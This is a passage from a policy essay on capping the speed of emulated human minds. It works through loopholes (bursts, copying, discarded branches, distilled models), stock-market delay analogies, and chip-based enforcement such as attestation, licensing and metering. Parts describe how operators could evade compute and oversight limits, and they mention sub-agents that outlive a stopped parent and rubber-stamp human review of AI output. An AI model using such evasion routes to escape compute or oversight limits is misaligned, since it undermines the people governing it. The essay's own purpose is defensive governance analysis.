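For a hundred copies this is 0.995 per cent, against 1 per cent if the machine read each copy's synapses separately, so batching would save half a per cent of the traffic. Copies doing nearly the same thing would overlap more, but an operator would mostly want copies with different jobs.

Batching doesn't break a speed cap, since every copy stays within it. It could make many copies cheaper to run, but much less so for emulated people than for language models.

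### A year in a day

Pausing can defeat a cap that limits only average speed. If the law allows an annual average of 1×, the city's finance official could stay switched off for 364 days, then run at 365× and live through a whole year on the remaining day. Under an annual average of 10×, hardware capable of 1,000× would let her live ten years in 3.65 days. She could start after the committee's meeting on Monday evening and finish on Friday morning.

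This depends on the hardware. The chips described earlier might reach 5× at best, so a year of her life would take them 73 days. But even with those chips, the operator has an innocent reason to run people in bursts. Each machine has memory for only one brain, so five people running continuously need five machines. If one machine can run at 5×, the five could take turns on it and still average 1× each.

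Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, thinks brief speed-ups could be cheap if an emulation's hardware can absorb a lot of heat, so that it runs hot for a short time and cools down afterwards. A kilogram of copper that warms by 40 degrees absorbs about 15 kilojoules, which is what a 700-watt chip gives off in 22 seconds. If its circuits could go faster, a chip with that much copper attached could draw double its usual power for 22 seconds before it needed better cooling.

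For longer bursts, Hanson suggests moving the emulation to faster hardware, though he warns that switching could be expensive. Copying the brain need not take long. Erdil puts the network bandwidth of each H100 in a typical cluster at 50 gigabytes per second, so 20,000 chips could each send 80 gigabytes in 1.6 seconds at best. The larger expense is owning a fast machine that sits idle between bursts, which an operator can avoid by having many emulations take turns on it.

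Keeping a mind paused costs very little, because it needs only memory and no computing. AI Impacts reports Hanson's estimate of the speed at which an emulation's memory costs as much as its computing. His middle estimate is one ten-billionth of human speed, and his range runs from one hundred-trillionth to one millionth. At the middle estimate, storing a paused mind for a year costs as much as running it at human speed for 3 milliseconds. At the highest, it costs as much as running it for 32 seconds.

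Those estimates may be too low for the two-petabyte brain described earlier. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, the disks for it would cost $40,000, the same as renting its 20,000 chips for one hour. If the disks lasted five years, a year of storage would cost as much as 12 minutes of running. Storage would still be very cheap, but loading her from a hundred 20-terabyte disks, each reading about 250 megabytes per second, would take 22 hours. An operator who wanted her awake within minutes would have to pay for faster storage.

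### Limiting the burst

A shorter averaging period helps, but if the periods are fixed, an emulation can still use two allowances back to back. Under an annual average of 1×, the official could use up one year's allowance on 31 December and the next year's on 1 January, and so live two years in two days.

Computer networks deal with the same problem using a token bucket. (These tokens have nothing to do with the tokens of a language model.) *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, describes an imaginary bucket that fills at a steady rate r and holds at most B tokens. Sending a packet of data uses up a token, and a sender with an empty bucket has to wait. Tokens that arrive when the bucket is full are lost. For an emulation, each token could stand for one second of simulated time. In any period of t calendar seconds, the simulated time S would then have to satisfy

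$$S \le B+r\,t.$$

This holds for every period, whenever it starts, so the New Year trick no longer works. The method is in everyday use. For example, Anthropic's *Rate limits* says that customers' allowances refill continuously instead of resetting at fixed times.

A small bucket lets an emulation catch up after a short delay. The textbook gives the example of a sender who should send one packet every millisecond but sends one packet half a millisecond late. If the next packet had to wait a full millisecond after the late one, the sender would stay behind permanently. Similarly, if a fault stops a 10× emulation for 30 seconds, she falls five simulated minutes behind. With a bucket of five simulated minutes, she can catch up. The bucket also allows for brain activity that takes longer to compute at some moments than at others.

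How much more than this a law should allow depends on what people could do with a burst. According to the Tor Project's *Network background*, a sender can keep up its top speed M for a time of B/(M − r). The table applies this formula to an average speed r of 10× and hardware with a top speed M of 1,000×.

| Bucket size B (simulated time) | Longest burst at 1,000× | Time to refill while paused | Most simulated time in a week |
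|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.3 seconds | 30 seconds | 70 days |
| 1 hour | 3.6 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 days |
| 1 day | 87 seconds | 2.4 hours | 71 days |
| 1 week | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 77 days |
| 1 year | 8.9 hours | 36.5 days | 435 days |

A one-day bucket adds only one day to the seventy the official lives between weekly meetings, so the committee would hardly notice. But someone negotiating with her across a table would, because she could think for a whole day in under a minute and a half. A one-year bucket lets her live a year overnight, which is the problem the bucket was meant to solve. If two emulated sides each had a 40-day bucket, they could finish the forty-round negotiation described earlier in about an hour.

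The textbook's remedy is to limit the sender with two buckets. One has a high rate and a tiny capacity to limit the peak, and the other has a lower rate and a larger capacity to limit the average. For emulations, a law might set a peak of 50× and an average of 10× with a one-day bucket. The longest burst at 50× would then last 36 minutes, during which the official would live through 30 hours.

Network equipment can delay excess packets, drop them, or mark them and let them through. Delaying an emulation would only slow her down, and she would notice nothing from the inside. Marking would mean letting her finish the burst and fining the operator afterwards. Dropping would be much nastier, because the operator would have to return her to an earlier saved state and erase thoughts she had already had.

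Copying creates a loophole. If every new copy starts with a full one-day bucket, the operator can run the official at 1,000× for 87 seconds, save her, and start a copy from the saved state with another full bucket. By repeating this, the operator can keep her running at 1,000× indefinitely while each copy obeys the law. To prevent this, a copy would have to inherit only what remained in the original's bucket, and copies running at the same time would have to divide it. Otherwise, N copies with a bucket of B each could save up their allowances and spend N × B together. One option is to apply the limit to a whole organisation, as Anthropic does with its own limits.

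### Awake only when it matters

Pausing also helps an emulation who never runs faster than a biological person. Suppose a political leader wakes for one hour each week, at 1×, to make the most important decisions. After a century in office she has lived 5,200 hours, or about seven months. She may outlast every opponent without growing old, bored or forgetful. No token bucket prevents this, because her average speed is 1/168 of human speed, far below any cap.

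The arrangement leaves her a week out of date each time she wakes, and she may spend most of the hour reading. She also depends on whoever decides when to wake her and what to put in the briefing, and that person could end up with much of her power.

Emulations with more routine jobs could use pauses to avoid tiredness. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects employers will want to run sleep and leisure very fast so that somebody is nearly always at work. Sixteen hours off would take 58 seconds at 1,000× but 96 minutes under a 10× cap, which would make this approach noticeably less convenient.

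Copying gets the same result at 1×. An operator could save the official after a good night's sleep, start a new copy from that state for every eight-hour shift, and pause or delete the copy when the shift ends. But no copy would remember the earlier shifts. Combining the copies' memories would solve this, though a reply on Overcoming Bias assumes that merging diverged copies will not be feasible for some time after the first emulations. Until then, each copy would have to rely on notes.

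### A thousand tries at one day

An operator can avoid the need for notes by keeping one of the copies. The operator branches a thousand copies from one saved state, runs them all for a day at 1×, and keeps only the one who did best. She remembers her own day and continues from there. Her clock correctly shows that she has lived one day, but the operator has simulated a thousand days in total. This would not break a speed cap, because no copy ever runs faster than 1×.

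Nobody seems to have studied this for emulations, but simple probability shows how useful branching could be. Suppose a problem needs twenty insights in a fixed order, and a person working on the next one has a 5 per cent chance of finding it each day. She would need 400 days on average, or 20 per insight. With a thousand branches, at least one is practically certain to find the next insight every day. The operator keeps that branch, makes a thousand copies of it, and has all twenty insights after 20 days. The branches each run at human speed, but together they finish as quickly as one mind running at 20×. A hundred branches would be almost as fast, and would use about five times as much total simulated time as the person working alone.

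The gain is larger when insights are rarer. If the daily chance is 1 in 1,000, one person needs about 55 years to find all twenty. A thousand branches would have a 63 per cent chance of finding the next insight each day and would finish in about 32 days. That is over 600 times faster and uses about 1.6 times as much total simulated time.

These figures assume that the chance of an insight is the same every day, whatever happened the day before. If an insight needs three weeks of work, no branch will have found it by evening and the operator will have nothing to select. Discarding the other branches also discards what they learned, including which ideas fail. Longer branches would help, but the operator could select less often. However long the branches are, the twenty insights would take at least twenty days if each needs a day and has to follow the last.

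Selection also needs a good judge. If the quality of a day's work follows a bell curve across branches, the best of ten should be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of a thousand 3.2 and the best of a million 4.9. If the judge's scores correlate with actual quality at only 0.5, those gains are halved. Branching should suit mathematics, because checking a proof is easy. Choosing the best of a thousand budgets is much harder, because nobody will know for years how well they worked.

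The branches also need to differ. A deterministic program given identical inputs would produce the same day a thousand times, so the operator would have to vary the branches' instructions or add some randomness. The branches can't all test their ideas in the real world either, since a thousand of them can rehearse a speech but only one can give it to the real audience. They could rehearse a negotiation much better if the operator also had a copy of the person on the other side.

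A limit on total simulated time would count all these branches, including the ones that the operator deletes.

### Passing work between short lives

Somebody restarted from the same saved state every shift has to continue work she doesn't remember doing. Ought, a research organisation, tested something similar on people in 2018 while studying "factored cognition", the idea that people or machines can solve hard problems by dividing them into small parts that make sense on their own.

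*Solving math problems by relay* describes the experiment, in which 103 programmers volunteered to work on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, using a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, then handed over to somebody who had not seen any of it. The organisers estimated that one of these programmers, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. The programmers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total, and solved four.

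The longest chain had 41 players, who worked ten minutes each for a total of nearly seven hours. They made substantial progress, but their code still had a one-line mistake when the last player finished, probably because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find the fault. Another group missed the correct answer by about a hundred-millionth. One participant remembered opening ten pages of notes and spending the whole turn reading them. That participant did best when an earlier player had left a clear, separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

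The experiment is weak evidence against relays. Its organisers did not rigorously compare it with people working alone, and they thought players might improve with practice. Each puzzle also received an average of only 72 minutes of work, and only 25 of the 40 chains had more than five players.

Longer shifts would remove much of the difficulty. If reading the notes takes eight minutes of a ten-minute shift, a relay takes five times as long as one person who remembers everything. If reading takes half an hour of an eight-hour shift, the relay takes only about 7 per cent longer, although the notes will grow. Copies of one person would also find the notes easier to follow than strangers would. The participant compared the relay to returning to one's own project after a long break, when missing notes make it slow to start again.

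A relay still can't beat a speed cap, because its members work one after another. At best it matches a single worker who never gets tired. To finish sooner, the copies have to work on separate parts at the same time. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes an app for this called Mosaic, which divides a question into smaller questions, then divides those again. In Ought's 2019 experiments with Mosaic, each participant saw only one part of the tree of questions.

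Programmers have developed a similar method called "microtasking". *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming* explains that each developer gets a small job in an environment where the code and tools are already set up, so newcomers can start editing immediately. They spend less time learning about the project, but one developer's job is split among several people, whose work then needs coordinating.

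The language-model experiments described earlier suggest that such methods stop working when each step depends on the result of the previous one. A faction leader could have day-old copies check a thousand details of her thirty-year plan. But before they could write the plan, she would have to divide it into parts that a newcomer could finish in a day, and she might not know what those parts were until she had done most of the thinking.

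## What kind of rule would still work against these substitutes?

The thousand branches that find 20 insights in 20 days don't break a speed cap, because each runs at 1×. A law meant to stop them has to limit something besides the speed of each running emulation. It could cap the total simulated time of everyone copied from the same person, or set a compute budget for each office. It could also delay emulations' actions without limiting how fast they think. The city's finance official could then run as fast as she liked, but a payment she ordered on Monday would not go out until the following Monday, and the committee could cancel it before then.

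The table compares these three rules with an ordinary speed cap.

| Way round the rule | Speed cap on each running emulation | Cap on total simulated time for all copies of one person | Compute budget for an office | Delay on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More copies | no protection | works | works | same wait, but more proposals to check |
| Bursts | works if the cap applies at every moment | needs a separate limit on peak speed | partly works, since one person can use all the chips | same wait |
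| Discarded branches | no protection | works if deleted branches count | works | same wait, but better proposals |
| Distilled models | no protection unless the law covers them | works only if they count as copies | weak, because they need fewer chips | same wait |
| Advisers outside the rule | no protection | no protection | works only if outside help counts | same wait, unless the advisers can act themselves |

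Under a cap on total simulated time, somebody could still save up time for a burst unless the law added a token bucket, which limits how much unused time can accumulate.

A compute budget has a similar weakness if the law counts chip-hours. An office entitled to 200,000 chips for 30 days could rent two million for three days and run ten people at 10×. Limiting the number of chips in use at any moment would prevent this, provided the state can check the number. But the office could still pause nine people and give their chips to the tenth, who would then run at up to about 10×.

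Distilled models weaken a compute budget much more. If one needs 1/300 as much computing as an emulation, chips for ten emulated people could run about 3,000 distilled models. A law could cap the number of minds as well as the chips. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar combination for today's AI agents, with ceilings on how many sub-agents run at once, how often they call other software and how much computing they use. The ceilings are meant to limit the damage if sub-agents keep running after someone has stopped the agent in charge of them.

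Election law often treats spending that a candidate coordinates more strictly than spending by independent supporters. Bostrom and Shulman expect that campaign finance laws may need revision because those laws assume people are bad at coordinating. A copy of the candidate could run a supporting campaign without contacting her, since the copy would already know what she wanted. A compute budget that exempted independent advisers would have the same gap.

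### Counting one person's copies

Only the cap on all copies of one person requires the state to decide who is a copy of whom. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even an exact copy might count as a new person or as a second instance of the original. The question gets harder once the copies have lived apart or somebody has edited them.

The simplest rule ignores such changes and gives everyone descended from one scan a single shared allowance forever. Suppose a plumber has a million copies at work. Under a shared cap of 1×, each could run for about 32 seconds a year. The law would in effect ban mass copying, and it would make people share an allowance even if they had not spoken for decades.

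A legislature might instead treat copies as separate people once they had lived, say, one simulated year apart, but people could then gain extra allowances by saving backups. If a woman saves a backup on 1 January and carries on living, by the next January she has lived a year that the backup hasn't, so it can wake up and claim its own allowance. If every version does the same each year, there will be four people with full allowances after two years and 1,024 after ten. Bostrom and Shulman observe that two instances of an AI may be more alike than a human being is to her much younger self. Since the law holds people responsible for what they did years ago, they think related instances might also share rights and responsibilities.

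A rule that measured how different the copies have become would encourage superficial edits to them. The physicist Kent (2019) encounters this problem in *Replication Ethics*, which asks whether a billion identical emulated lives are worth more than one. He imagines an AI that tries to create as many valuable lives as possible. If it is instructed not to count identical lives separately, it will probably produce small variations on a single life. The instructions therefore need a measure of distance between lives, which Kent doesn't provide. He also warns that some measures might rate ordinary human lives as too similar to count in full.

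An operator could exploit a legal threshold in the same way, by changing a copy's accent and a few childhood memories but not her politics. The similarity that matters most for a speed law is probably whether the copies will work for the same side. That is harder to measure than memory, and the operator would want to preserve it.

Dividing the allowance when someone is copied would avoid most of this. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar for elections, where anyone who makes duplicates of herself might have to share her voting power with them. Under the same rule for time, a woman with an allowance of 1× could make a copy, keep 0.6× and give the copy 0.4×. Each would own her share permanently, so nobody would need to decide whether they were still the same person. Any further allowance would have to come from the state, which could use the limits on reproduction that Shulman and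 Bostrom suggest, including permits under a quota and a bond large enough to meet the offspring's needs.

The plumber's copies would still have very little time each, because the total is the same as under one shared allowance. But the rule works better in unusual cases. An edited copy keeps her share however much she changes. If engineers merged two people, the merged person could hold both shares. A distilled model could draw on the share of the person it imitates, though a model trained on ten thousand people would need another arrangement.

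Illegal copies would be harder to treat fairly. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, so that there is less to gain from making them. But a copy with no time allowance would have to stay paused, which would punish her for someone else's crime. It would be fairer to give her an allowance and forbid her to work for whoever made her.

### Delays on stock exchanges

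Stock markets provide the best evidence on delays, and Sandberg uses them as his example of a speed limit that governments can impose. When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers at the old price may remain on others for a moment. A fast trader can buy at the old price before the seller withdraws the offer. Economists call this latency arbitrage, and it rewards whoever reacts first to information available to everyone.

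Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. They used 2.2 billion messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange from 43 days in 2015, according to a summary in NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. The messages included failed orders, so the researchers could see who lost each race as well as who won.

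Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100 index. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, and they made up about 20 per cent of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses. The average race was worth about half the smallest step by which a price can move, but they estimate that the total at stake in the world's stock markets is around $5 billion a year.

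IEX, an American exchange, tries to prevent such races by sending incoming orders through a coil of cable that delays them by 350 microseconds, 35 to 70 times as long as a typical London race. During the delay, IEX's computers can detect price changes elsewhere and update some of its customers' orders. No human investor can react in 350 microseconds, so the delay helps people only because a computer acts for them.

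The delay raised a legal problem, because American rules protected an exchange's quoted prices only if traders could act on them immediately. Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and BATS vigorously opposed IEX's application, according to Fortune (2016), but the Securities and Exchange Commission approved it in June 2016. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves IEX's Registration as National Securities Exchange, Updates Automated Trading Interpretation* explains that the commission reinterpreted "immediate" to allow a deliberate delay too short to interfere with fair access to prices. The commission's proposal had suggested that anything under a millisecond might qualify, according to Markets Media. WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown* reported that some of the exchanges that had objected were soon planning delays of their own.

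The measured results are fairly encouraging. IEX moved shares to its new exchange in alphabetical order, so *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) could compare shares that had moved with those still waiting. It found that trading costs fell on average. Exchange trading and the delay began together for each share, so their effects are hard to separate. Zhu (2022) also found that IEX's delay improved the market, but that a delay at NYSE American made little difference. *Order protection through delayed messaging* (Aldrich et al., 2017) gives both delays as 350 microseconds, so length can't be all that matters.

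A delay doesn't necessarily end competition over speed, either. In a model by Aoyagi (2021), fast traders may want to buy more speed as the delay gets longer.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) propose a bigger change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. Exchanges now process orders one at a time as they arrive. Under the proposal, they would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then settle them together in an auction at a single price. If news arrives during the interval, a slow seller usually has time to withdraw an old offer, and if she doesn't, the buyers have to outbid one another for it. A trader who is 100 microseconds faster than everybody else gains only when the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds, a thousandth of the interval. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors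 pay to trade immediately, by 17 per cent. They based this estimate on races under the existing system, not on a test of batch auctions.

A legislature could copy the idea by accepting proposals only on the first of each month, so that nobody would gain by submitting one before the others. This would reduce the advantage of fast minds less than that of fast traders, because a trader in a 10-microsecond race has almost nothing to think about. An emulated negotiator running at 10× would have ten months to think between deadlines, and would still arrive better prepared than slower negotiators. The market results also come from delays of a fraction of a millisecond, so they are weak evidence about waits of a week or a month.

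### How much a wait evens things up

Suppose a decision takes W days of thought at human speed, and the law then imposes a wait of D days before it takes effect. A person at 1× needs W + D days in all, and an emulation running at speed ratio r needs W/r + D. The emulation is therefore faster by a factor of

$$\frac{W+D}{W/r+D},$$

which can never exceed 1 + W/D, however fast she runs.

With a 30-day wait added to every decision, a 10× emulation finishes one that needs three days of thought only 1.09 times as fast as a person would. The factor is 1.8 for a decision that needs 30 days of thought and 9.3 for a plan that needs ten years. A fixed delay therefore does most to even up quick decisions and very little to even up long-term planning, where speed matters most.

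*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* shows the same effect in simulations of agents that make discoveries by running tests. A superintelligent agent picks the most useful available test 90 per cent of the time, an ordinary agent does so 10 per cent of the time, and both otherwise choose at random. In a purely digital setting, the ordinary agent took 8.6 times as long as the superintelligent one to finish. When ten of the hundred possible discoveries also required slow authorisation, it took only 2.8 times as long. Adding the same wait to both agents' totals would produce that drop if the wait were about 3.2 times as long as the superintelligent agent's work. For an agent that chose almost entirely at random, the ratio fell from 77 to 18, which implies a wait of about 3.5 times that work. The agents differ in judgement rather than speed,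 but a fixed wait narrows either kind of lead.

All this assumes the emulation has to see the result of one decision before making the next. If she doesn't have to, she can start a new decision every day, and after the first month one will take effect every day.

The law also has to define what counts as an action. Sandberg discusses circuit breakers, which halt trading when a market behaves in some specified way. They stop events described in advance but may miss others, which can create a false sense of security. A delay on the finance official's payments wouldn't cover a phone call in which she persuades a bank to make one. Software that approves payments by itself, which also avoids a limit on decisions, would have to wait only once.

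Waiting can do harm too. Sandberg notes that staying in a dangerous situation may be worse than taking a risk to get out of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight of AI agents to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. On that principle, the official could repair a burst water main immediately but would have to wait several months to sell the waterworks.

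### Ten councillors and a 30-day review

Suppose ten emulated councillors, each limited to 1×, draft a country's laws, and a biological legislature has 30 days to review each bill before voting. Each councillor lives through the same 30 days as each legislator, but the ten councillors have 300 days of thought between them. If a bill takes 300 days of work, they can write one a month.

If the law caps only the speed of each running emulation, every councillor can make 99 copies of herself. The council then has 30,000 days of thought a month, or about 82 years. The copies duplicate some of one another's work, but they can easily divide separate bills among themselves, so the legislature might receive close to a hundred bills a month. The cap still slows any reasoning that has to be done in order. If a legislator raises a new objection on day 29, each of the thousand emulations has only one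 day to think about it.

A cap on all copies of each councillor keeps the total at 300 days. A hundred copies of one councillor would get 7.2 hours each per month, and discarded branches would use up the allowance just as quickly. But without a peak limit, a councillor on hardware that reaches 5× could pause while the legislators published their objections, then spend her whole 30 days on those objections in the last six days of the month. A token bucket holding one day would reduce those 30 days to seven. The council could also hire 990 advisers scanned from other people, each with her own allowance. They would lack the councillors' memories, and some might disagree with the councillors or talk to the press, so they would be less useful and less dangerous than copies.

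A compute budget for ten people at 1× would be about 200,000 chips. If the budget also covered outside computing, every extra emulated adviser would take the place of a councillor. AI systems would not each displace a councillor, because they need far fewer chips. Pausing two councillors would free 40,000 chips, enough to run 2,500 to 5,000 copies of a leading AI model by the 2026 estimate described earlier. To prevent that, the law would have to reserve the chips for emulations or limit the council's AI separately.

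If the rule only delayed actions, the councillors could run at 100×, and each would live through more than eight years during one 30-day review. The legislature would still get its 30 days before any bill took effect, but by then the council would have prepared for almost every objection. It could receive a question on Monday and answer it on Tuesday after a hundred days of study. The council could also write a hundred bills a month without making any copies, which would leave the legislature about seven hours for each, even if it worked around the clock.

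The legislature could protect itself by reviewing one bill at a time and restarting the 30 days after every amendment. The council could then use its extra time only to improve that bill or to make its flaws harder to find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome, and that without these, approval becomes largely a formality. A delay supplies only the time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The same may well be true of a bill that ten people have polished for eight years, so it would help the legislators to write down what they want from a law before they read the draft.

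Combining the delay with the compute budget would help more. With only 200,000 chips, the councillors would again have about 300 days of thought between them during each review. They could still replace one another with AI, but any bill the AI wrote would also have to wait 30 days.

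## Could computer chips enforce the limit?

A compute budget works only if outsiders can count the operator's chips, and a speed cap requires a record of simulated time that they can trust. Because the operator owns the building and writes the software, that record has to come from a part of the machine that the operator cannot alter, and the chip is the obvious candidate.

Chips are suited to enforcing a limit because people can't copy them the way they copy programs. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a way to check compliance with rules on training large AI models, based on the fact that training takes so many specialised chips that it leaves a large physical footprint. A manufacturer can also refuse to supply a chip, whereas nobody can recall a program once it has spread. According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think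 tank CNAS, the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips lies within a few allied countries, so they could add a feature to all new ones by agreeing among themselves.

Emulations should be harder to hide than training runs, because even a slow emulation needs about 20,000 chips, while a developer can train a model on fewer chips by taking longer. However, nobody seems to have designed a chip mechanism for emulated minds. The published designs are for AI training and export control, and applying them to a speed cap takes some extrapolation.

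### What a chip could check

A chip's location is the simplest thing to check. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with a private key stored inside it, so no other device can answer in its place. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, expect this method to identify the right country, or a much smaller area if the landmark is close. An inspector couldn't work out speed from the location, but could use it to decide which buildings to visit.

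Offline licensing gives a regulator more power. The chip works only while it holds a current licence, a small file that the regulator has signed for that chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could deliver by updating the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Existing chips with certain fairly common security features could support it within a year. Petrie and colleagues regard an expiring licence as the only reliable remote off switch, because an owner could block a shutdown signal but can't forge a new licence.

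A usage meter counts the operations a chip performs. In the scheme that Petrie and colleagues describe, each chip attaches a signed receipt to its intermediate results, recording how many operations went into them. The next chip adds its own operations and passes on the total. The owner can then prove that a model took fewer than some number of operations without revealing anything else about it. If a month's receipts, including those for idle time, add up to the data centre's full capacity, they also show that there was no room for a secret job.

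Attestation identifies the software a chip has loaded. As a program loads, a protected part of the chip calculates and signs the program's hash, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters the program. A verifier compares this with the hash of the approved program. CNAS notes that the necessary features are already common. Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and iPhones use similar ones to block unauthorised apps.

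Chips could also restrict which other chips they work with. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility of limiting how many AI chips an owner can interconnect. In a design called a fixed set, each chip exchanges data quickly with a fixed group of partners and only slowly with anything else.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would combine all of these. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by expert physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip, and that regulators be able to change the rules without new hardware. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second, "guarantee" processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect, encrypt and sign everything that passes. The guarantee processor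 could just report on the chip or also block forbidden work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers giving this job to the network interface controller, which already handles a server's traffic. That would suit an emulation, since the spikes passing between servers go through this controller.

### What exists in late 2026

The most advanced product is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia made generally available in May (NVIDIA, 2026). Customers install an open-source program on their servers, which sends Nvidia's cloud service readings of power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth and the health of the connections between chips. It also checks that the firmware is genuine. Nvidia's software estimates location from these readings and from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of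 AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. For the two newest generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which follow the H100's generation, the service adds cryptographic attestation of the components and their configuration, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

The service was voluntary at first, which made it weak against smuggling, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use it. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is enough to hold five emulated people. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. By design,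 the software cannot switch off a chip or change what the chip does.

The main legislation is the Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop chips from being smuggled to China. A House committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026. The bill's text did not strictly require location verification, although Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* repeated a congressional press release that said it would. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition that would allow "periodic on-site audits" instead, and ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the bill forced nobody to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. The Commerce Department would have a year to impose a mechanism of its choice.

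By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The bill was not yet law. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, it would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia later decided to make customers install software that checks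 location, which supports his account, though a determined owner could still deceive such software.

All of this concerns where a chip is and whether it is genuine. Operation metering, cluster limits and flexHEGs are still designs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing and fixed sets in parallel. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough, and they would then have to replace the chips already in use.

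### Counting simulated time

A speed cap would use several of these mechanisms one after another. First, the operator registers the emulation software. A reviewer finds the part of the program that tracks simulated time, confirms that it works, and signs the program's hash. The reviewer also has to check that nobody has rescaled the model's durations to make this clock inaccurate. Those durations may be stored in the data that describes the brain rather than in the program, and the reviewer can't sign a fixed hash of all that data because it changes whenever the emulated person learns something. The operator would therefore have to store the basic time constants separately and register them too.

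Next, every chip attests that it is running the registered program. An emulation is one program spread over 20,000 chips, so the chips also have to confirm one another's identity. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that confidential computing on GPUs, which protects a program from the machine's owner, did not yet cover work spread across several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Nvidia's monitoring service attests only to firmware and configuration, so it would not show which program was simulating a brain.

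The chips then count steps. At 0.1 simulated milliseconds per step, an emulation running at exactly 10× takes 360 million steps in a calendar hour. The count proves little unless the clock is right, and the operator could supply a clock that runs fast, so that six minutes look like an hour. To prevent this, a regulator could send the machine an unpredictable number at time s₁ and receive it back at time q₁, signed together with the current count. Since the machine couldn't have known the number in advance, it must have signed between those two moments. The regulator repeats the exchange later, at s₂ and q₂. If the count has risen by n steps of Δt each, the average speed ratio r satisfies

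$$\frac{n\,\Delta t}{q_2-s_1}\le r\le\frac{n\,\Delta t}{s_2-q_1}.$$

With a reply time of a tenth of a second and an hour between exchanges, this determines the average speed to within about 0.003 per cent. If the exchanges are one second apart, the error is about 10 per cent. Hourly exchanges would miss a 36-second burst at 1,000× followed by a pause, because the average for the hour would still be 10×. Limiting the peak speed therefore requires a secure clock inside the machine, which the regulator can check against outside time.

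If the operator restores the emulated person from an earlier save, any count stored with her brain also returns to its earlier value. A cap on total simulated time therefore needs counters that are kept on the chips and never run backwards. Receipts could carry each brain's history from one set of chips to the next, as they do for operations, so that time simulated in deleted branches would still count.

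Finally, the machine either reports a breach or prevents it. To prevent one, the guarantee processor would hold back the next spikes until the allowance permits another step. The chips advance together, so a delay on one delays all the others.

| Stage | What it needs | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the program | a legal definition of an emulation, and reviewers who can check its simulated clock | signed software, as on phones | human emulation software and a standard for reviewing it |
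| Attest that it is running | signed reports from all the chips, covering the program itself | attestation of firmware and configuration on recent Nvidia chips | a proven system for a program on 20,000 chips |
| Count steps against a clock | counters that only go up, and time from a trusted source | both, in other kinds of secure device | a meter for simulated time |
| Report or refuse | a trusted processor between the chip and the network | firmware that limits particular kinds of work | a version that withstands a hostile owner |

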